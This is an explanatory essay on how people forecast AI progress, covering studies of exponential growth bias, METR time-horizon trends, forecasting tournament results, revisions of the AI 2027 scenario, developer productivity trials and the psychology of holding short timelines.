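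This matters for AI because a timeline is an estimate of when something will happen. If the students had reasoned in a straight line, adding 26% of 974 every day, they would have said that a million cases was almost eleven years away. Their median answer was 30 days, so they can hardly have reasoned that way. The straight-line method gives equally absurd dates for AI. The time horizon would take about 29 years to reach 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, compared with 22 months if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. The experiments on quantities don't show that people's AI timelines are too long by anything like that much.

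Timmers and Wagenaar had found something similar with series that shrink. They gave 35 students at Utrecht 30 seconds to judge each of 21 falling series and told them not to use formal mathematics. When students predicted the 1980 value, their answers reflected more than half of the true rate of change, compared with a fifth for growing series, and the best quarter of students were about right. Students who estimated when a series would reach a given level did even better. Many growing quantities have a shrinking counterpart. As prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol, and as AI improves, the cost of using it for a particular task may fall.

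A table helps readers only if it includes future values. A table of past values gives them the same kind of series that Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants extrapolated so badly. Continuing the table into the future, like the five steps in the third coronavirus study, saves readers from doing the compounding themselves. "27 hours now, 270 in a year, 2,700 in two years" should therefore mislead fewer people than "21% a month", if the trend holds.

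People also misjudge exponential growth less on logarithmic charts, where steady doubling is a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend various trends and found that they extended straight ones precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 epidemic charts. They underestimated growth most on ordinary charts that showed an epidemic at an advanced stage, and much less on logarithmic ones.

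However, a person can extend a line on a logarithmic chart correctly without understanding what it means. An increase from 27 hours to 270 takes up as much space as one from 16 minutes to 2.7 hours, because both are tenfold. The chart also makes continued doubling look like the natural outcome, since the reader only has to extend a straight line.

### Has anyone tested judgements of AI?

In the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting* (University of Utah, 2018), Meikle set out to show that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI. Meikle's six online studies with Americans support the idea less than the dissertation's theme suggests.

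In the first, 213 people said when computers would be able to do various tasks, or when they had become able to. AI could already do four of the tasks by the time of the study in September 2017, but the median answers put all four in the future. The median for beating a professional at poker was 2020, though an AI had done it that year. For identifying types of cancer in patients, which Meikle dates to 2016, the median was 2030. Between 5% and 15% of people thought that computers would never manage these tasks. The participants had underestimated AI, but they may have missed the news, and nobody had shown them a trend and asked them to continue it.

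In Meikle's second study, 388 people estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person, or a computer that could convince a judge it was human in an hour-long Turing test. Meikle expected their dates to be later than those AI experts had given, but they were earlier. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the public's median was 2040 and the experts' was 2045. For the Turing test, the medians were 2030 and 2040. The experts had answered four to eight years before the public, so the groups had seen different evidence, but there is no sign here that ordinary people expect AI to take longer because they misjudge exponential growth. The finding fits Schonger and Sele's result that people do better when the question asks for a date.

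The third study did find a huge bias, but in estimates of how bank deposits grow. In it, 455 people estimated what $1 would become at growth rates from 10% to 500% a year. Over 20 years, 61% guessed too low at 10% growth, and 92% did at 100% growth, which turns the dollar into more than a million. Meikle argues that computing power has grown at comparable rates, so we should expect people to underestimate AI too. That follows only if people think of AI as a number that doubles, and the second study gives some reason to doubt that they do.

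The fourth study came closer to testing how people judge compounding in AI. In it, 802 people chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then told them what their answers implied after 50 years. For example, a person who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Average agreement with the implied outcome, on a seven-point scale, was 4.3 for the human comparison and 4.5 for the chimpanzee comparison, barely above the midpoint. People may have failed to appreciate the effect of compounding, or they may have sensibly decided that no growth rate lasts for 50 years.

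The last study illustrates how easily people get exponential arithmetic wrong. Some participants read that computers would replace 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018 and that the number would rise by 50% a year. Meikle then asked how strongly they agreed that computers would replace people in essentially all jobs by 2055. At 50% growth a year, computers would reach that point by about 2037.

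Few studies have directly tested whether people misjudge exponential growth in AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but it relies on the general finding that people tend to think linearly, not on an experiment about AI. A good test would show people METR's time-horizon measurements up to a certain date, ask some to predict the horizon a year later and others to predict when it would pass a given length, and compare their answers with what happened. It would also need to ask whether they expected the trend to last, because a low forecast could come from either misjudging compound growth or reasonably doubting that the trend would continue.

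### If growth slows down

A person can compound perfectly and still make a bad forecast, because few things grow exponentially for long. An epidemic runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, acknowledge that most of the processes in this field of research eventually meet limits, so that an S-curve may describe them better in the long run. An S-curve starts out almost exponential, rises most steeply at its inflection point, and then levels off. Its simplest form, the logistic curve, is

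h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time of the inflection, when h has reached half of K.

Suppose AI's time horizon is 27 hours and is currently growing fast enough to double in 3.6 months, but on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours. In three months it will be about 47 hours, compared with 48 under exponential growth, and no available measurement could distinguish the two. It will be 139 hours after a year and 194 after two. Someone who compounded correctly would have predicted 270 hours and then 2,700, while someone who ignored compounding would have predicted 96 and then 165. The second person's predictions are much closer because ignoring compounding happened to resemble the slowdown.

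In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) raised this objection to METR's trend in their paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had reported that S-curves fitted to its data would not reach their inflection point until far in the future, but Ge and colleagues fitted one whose inflection point had already passed. They also proposed a model in which AI's basic abilities and its reasoning improve at separate rates, and proved that overall progress in such a model would reach an inflection point soon. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own.

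Progress since then has not followed the curve Ge and colleagues fitted, on which each gain after the inflection point should be smaller than the last. The longest measured horizon rose from about 12 hours in March to 27 in November, though METR changed its tasks in between. The doubling time has also been getting shorter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR estimates of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023, and METR's November estimate is equivalent to about 110 days. Ge and colleagues seem to have been wrong about when the curve would bend, though they were right that early data can fit both kinds of curve.

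In the September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued that AI's exponential trend had held for years and that it would be very surprising if it stopped now. Schrittwieser compared people who dismissed AI because it still made mistakes with commentators who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because there were still few cases. Extrapolating the trend, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's measured horizon, the length of task at which models have a 50% success rate, passed eight hours by March, although most people would expect a higher success rate from a model said to work a full day alone.

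This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to stall merely because rapid growth feels implausible. A trend that has lasted seven years probably won't end in any particular month. But the argument gives no way to predict when the trend will end, and the argument gets weaker the further ahead one looks. The comparison with the coronavirus weakens Schrittwieser's case. By early April 2020, reported US cases were taking longer than three days to double, partly because people had changed their behaviour. Participants in the third coronavirus study who compounded the doubling time correctly for 15 days would have produced estimates that were too high.

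*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises a bolder version of the argument, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, write as though exponential growth were built into technology itself. A trend continues only as long as its causes do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to nearly eight, and next year's horizon would be about 78 hours. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

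The exponential shape also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian describes METR's key idea as anchoring AI ability to an outside scale, and doubling on that scale need not mean doubling in usefulness or anything else. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the trend to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The arithmetic may be sound, but it is unclear what 5,000 times more capable would mean. The paper itself says that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

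Forecasters can calculate compound growth with a spreadsheet, but they still have to judge which curve to use. Ben, who gave AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2029, might put 60% on the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months for another year, 25% on the doubling time lengthening to eight months, and 15% on a ceiling of 200 hours. The horizon next November would be roughly 270 hours in the first case, 78 in the second and 139 in the third. A measurement of 100 hours would count heavily against the first possibility, and he could lower his forecast for 2029 without deciding whether his intuitions about growth were any good.

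## Have forecasts of AI progress been too slow or too fast?

AI forecasts with specific dates test people's judgement of AI more directly than experiments about savings or epidemics do. The forecasters knew that the question was about AI, often had weeks to think, and could plot any trend they liked. Enough of their forecasts can now be checked to show some of the ways people go wrong.

### The existential risk tournament

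In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. According to Hadshar, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, 169 people took part over four months. Some were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts, many of them in AI or existential risk. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to help others be more accurate through their arguments. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

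The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about its scores on MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each question.

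| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, indicates how bad these forecasts were. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would score 0.84.

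The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating technology can't explain both sets of errors.

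Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

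Hadshar's summary of the forecasters' reasoning helps explain why they expected so little of AI. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that a large training run had already cost $60 million in 2023. Some forecasters wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that developers were running short of text to train on. Others considered a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of image-recognition software over seven years and argued that such rates "usually revert to the mean".

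These forecasters had seen the exponential trend but expected it to slow down, which is a different mistake from exponential growth bias. Their expectation may have been reasonable, because they could not have known how much money would go into AI after ChatGPT.

### Other forecasts that were too slow

In mid-2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2022. As the blog Planned Obsolescence recounted in 2023, the best MMLU score at the time of the contest was 44%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 57%, but it reached 68%. The best MATH score was about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% and thought even 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than theirs.

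Steinhardt's later forecasts were more accurate. In mid-2022 he gave probability distributions for scores in July 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. One year of feedback was apparently enough to correct most of his error on these two tests.

AI researchers as a group had a less one-sided record at first. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, they gave reasonably well-calibrated dates for a long list of milestones. Progress was faster than they expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. They did worse in mid-2022, when, for example, they thought AI would take years to be able to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT could do it within months.

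Forecasts of general AI moved the same way. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, 2037 when asked in 2022, and 2033 when asked in 2023. A lot happened in those two years, so large revisions may have been reasonable. But a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting too little to each piece of news.

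In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assesses forecasts from the eighteen months to October 2026, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. This forecast was more optimistic than those of most experts on the same panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

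The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median prediction was about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

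Todd attributes part of the error to reasonable hedging. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he didn't appreciate how test scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can go from doing badly on a test to nearly solving it in a few doublings.

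### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI. The respondents were unusually receptive to short timelines, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

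| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, soon raised to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
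| FrontierMath | 2%, soon raised to 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judges that the median respondent was mostly right about the tests, which is a little generous. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. But scores rose by 48 percentage points on OSWorld, when respondents expected about 36, and by 47 on Cybench, when they expected 27. Cybench is a hacking test, and some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it.

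The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that too.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The respondents had some of the shortest timelines, yet they underestimated AI revenue one year ahead by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was several months out of date, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

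People who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than people with longer timelines. The latter group was very slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate programming and then reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors said when they announced it that they were highly uncertain. Todd notes that the scenario was a modal forecast, meaning the most likely course of events. The most likely year can be well before the median if there is a long tail of later possibilities, so the forecasters could have considered 2027 the most likely year and still thought superintelligence would probably arrive later.

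In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that, by February 2026, the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

The average includes errors in both directions. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached $18 billion in the scenario and about $20 billion in reality. On time horizons, the result depends on which curve one uses. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the authors first published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as in a typical curve from the model they had meant to show.

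In February, it was fair to call the scenario too fast. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff taken into account, it would have run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

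Their forecasts then moved closer to the original dates again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Time horizons had been doubling faster than the three had assumed. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

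By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, before 2029. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic was published, Lifland and colleagues all expected that milestone in 2027. METR's estimate implied that AI was already speeding up research more than *AI 2027* had predicted, and that progress on this one measure was five months ahead of the scenario.

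Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Simple extensions of recent trends mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May. These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's estimate or on AI company staff's own reports of how much AI helps them. The group also could not determine why its model had given the speed-up so little chance, so nobody yet knows whether they have fixed the fault.

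Unlike the revisions on Metaculus, these moved the forecast later and then earlier again, so they are not evidence of a steady bias. They do show how much a careful forecast can change in nine months.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasts of human-level AI have the longest record of overoptimism. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites evidence from Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they made the forecast.

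Surveys of AI researchers only partly fit this pattern. In a survey published in 2018, the median date was 2061, more than forty years ahead, which is far too long to fit. In a 2023 survey it was 2047, which is 24 years ahead and does fit. According to the review, it is an open question whether the change was a response to real progress or a return to the old habit.

Business leaders and prominent scientists have made bolder predictions about particular years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of these by September, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The four it marked as missed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its one success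 in five doesn't represent forecasts in general. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, suggesting that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how AI affects their work now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested this. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task.

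They measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers expected S to be −24%, and after the study they thought it had been −20%. It was +19%. For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 48, and really took about 71. Experts did no better. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

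The trial was small, and the uncertainty interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The trial also tested AI in a difficult setting, since the developers already knew their large, mature projects well and had to meet high standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. They stressed that AI could be useful elsewhere and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

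In August 2025, METR began a second experiment on how AI affects developers' speed, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

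So the first trial is no longer a guide to how much AI helps programmers. Its finding about self-assessment is less dated, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done. This matters for timelines because Lifland and colleagues extrapolate, among other trends, how much AI company staff say AI speeds them up. That trend could still be informative if staff always exaggerated by the same proportion, but it will be too steep if they exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic.

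Even an accurate measure of time saved could mislead, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of some data in minutes. Building it by hand might have taken days, but the researcher might never have bothered, so AI has added only the value of the display. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI.

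### Abilities and effects

Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low, with SWE-bench Verified the main exception. Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and public opinion have not been consistently too low or too high.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below the company's own earlier projections.

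Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on total economic output and employment by now. This is compatible with the surge in revenue, since $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the American economy. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

Gains at one stage of a job can also disappear at the next. The same AI Forecast Ledger page summarises a study in which AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. The arithmetic is simple. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

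1 / (1 − f)

If AI takes over tasks that make up 20% of the time a job takes, the job can be done at most 1.25 times as fast, however good the AI is. The limit is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. AI's abilities could therefore grow quickly for years with modest effects on output, and those effects could then become very large within a short time.

Someone with short timelines therefore cannot infer from high test scores that a transformation is imminent. Nor can a sceptic infer that today's small effects will stay small, because effects would also be small shortly before the last few tasks were automated.

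### The case against short timelines

Most specialists do not expect AGI within five years. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about AI that could outperform all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. Superforecasters had a median year of 2047. Ben gives a 30% chance by the end of 2029, so he needs some reason to disagree with them.

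One reason is that the panel also underestimated progress on another question in the same survey. Experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts may have good reasons to think AGI is distant, but their dates for AGI deserve less trust if they depend on slow progress in the meantime.

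Many sceptics accept that progress will be fast but deny that it will lead quickly to AGI. Some of the most detailed criticism comes from within effective altruism, a movement whose members often have short timelines. Some of it addresses an argument by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that AI's research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency to get a 25-fold increase, and compare it with growth of about 4% a year in the number of human researchers.

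Critics reply that the comparison includes better tools for AI but not for people, who also get faster computers and better software every year. The factors behind AI's growth also depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably pay for fewer computers, and both sources of growth would slow. Critics add that many technologies improve rapidly at first and then slow down, as happened with the cost of reading a genome.

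Another criticism is that AI developers have done much less than the psychologists who study intelligence tests to check whether a test predicts performance at anything besides the test itself. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training, or because it relies on superficial patterns that fail when the problem changes. This criticism fits the evidence that AI does much worse at companies' own work than its time horizon would suggest.

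Sceptics can also point to the labour market. A large survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI found that using it had changed earnings and hours by less than 1%. New technologies often take decades to spread, because organisations have to retrain staff, change their procedures and deal with unreliable products.

Later events have undercut the sceptics' evidence about AI's abilities much more than their evidence about its effects. In the first half of 2025 they could cite a new set of mathematics problems on which the best model scored 25% and the rest below 5%. Within months, AI reached the olympiad gold standard. They also doubted that language models had significantly accelerated any part of science, which is hard to maintain now that AI has produced a computer-checked proof on Navier–Stokes and, as Todd reports, solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. The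 Danish findings, by contrast, are consistent with Todd's account of jobs and output in 2026.

The tournament forecasters also disagreed with believers in short timelines about whether more resources for AI would lead to explosive economic growth. Hadshar put the forecasters' estimates of spending and efficiency into an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' estimates, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, while the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75% for an event they defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. With the experts' estimates, the model gave 65%, while the experts themselves gave 16%. Even people who expected AI's resources to grow slowly would have had much shorter timelines if they had believed that such resources lead to explosive growth. Progress on tests since 2022 is only weak evidence about whether they were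 right to doubt this.

Anyone who expects short timelines therefore needs evidence that AI can take over whole jobs, including the parts that no test measures. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most important evidence of this kind, but outsiders cannot check most of it. If independent investigators found that AI was speeding up research at other companies, the case against short timelines would be much weaker.

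### How much can the record show about AGI?

How far to correct AGI forecasts for past errors depends on whether AGI is more like a high test score or more like an economic change, and people disagree about that. Suppose milestones on tests have arrived in half the time that experts expected. The panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050, which is 24 years away, and halving that time gives 2038. But the same experts were roughly right about jobs and economic output, and a correction based on those forecasts would leave the median at 2050.

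The number of past errors is also smaller than it looks. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, and a result like that would discredit the forecasts. But all four depended on language models improving quickly. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad result for the superforecasters, but it counts as one error rather than four.

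Researchers can check whether forecasts are calibrated when there are enough resolved questions, but they cannot do this for AGI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

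Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how much long-term risk they predicted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this accuracy declines on unusual ones. AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show whether their forecasts of AGI can be trusted either.

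We would learn much more about which forecasters to trust if AGI arrived than if it didn't. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts, of whom only five answered, gave it 9%. If Bostrom says yes, an observer who started out trusting the two groups equally should put 90% of that trust in the experts (9 / (9 + 1)). If he doesn't, the observer should put 52% in the superforecasters (99 / (99 + 91)), barely more than the original 50%.

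Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the start of 2028 and companies have been working at full speed, that will be clear evidence against Lifland and colleagues' forecast, but much weaker evidence against Ben's.

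## Why can people accept a short forecast without feeling it?

Suppose Ben has weighed the record of past forecasts and still gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Yet he may go about his day as though the 2030s will be much like the 2020s. Several people who take AI risk seriously describe a similar gap between the future they forecast and the one they feel they are heading for. They may secretly doubt the forecast, or their feelings may just respond to something other than the evidence.

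### Fast and slow worlds

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, a January 2025 essay, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes living in two worlds since learning about AI. In the Fast World, everything will change in less than ten years. In the Slow World, there is plenty of time, and a wasted day doesn't matter. She can stay in the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind returns to normal, "like I'm pulling my hand out of ice water".

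Whether Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse feels a short forecast depends a lot on her surroundings. In a June 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*, she says that looking at graphs on Twitter and talking to other worried people puts her in the Fast World, and that an evening at the pub with her housemates takes her out of it.

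Hastings-Woodhouse calls the Slow World a form of denial but defends it. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because that is part of being happy for them. Someone who expects the world to be unrecognisable in two years may feel less joy at an engagement and less grief at a death. She also worries that the Fast World leads people to pity anyone still making long-term plans and to spend money they later wish they had kept.

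In the interview she adds that short timelines may be wrong, so it makes sense to save money and make career bets that take a long time to succeed. Ben, for example, gives a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2029, so he should probably keep paying into his pension. Some of what looks like ignoring a short forecast is therefore a sensible response to its uncertainty rather than denial.

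In *Live like you only have 10 years left*, Rafael Ruiz replies that the Slow World is a way of avoiding the issue. Ruiz thinks that AI could soon bring either abundance or extinction, and that people who want to influence the outcome have to hurry. But Ruiz also cares little for weddings or evenings at the pub, which make up much of what Hastings-Woodhouse wants to protect, so the two could disagree about how to live even if they agreed on every probability.

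The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same gap in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he began working on the subject, he met some people who were frightened or depressed, and many others whose "head was convinced, but not their gut". These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experience, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is.

### Believing one thing and reacting to another

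In 2007 a glass walkway opened about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believed it would hold them, or they wouldn't have stepped onto it, yet some clung to the sides in fear. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) coined the word "alief" for the kind of automatic response these visitors had alongside their belief. An alief links a picture of the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to step back.

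Gendler argues that more familiar explanations don't fit. The visitors aren't pretending, and they haven't forgotten that the glass is solid. They aren't deceiving themselves either, since they readily say that the walkway is safe. They also aren't unsure, because they would bet that the glass will hold if asked.

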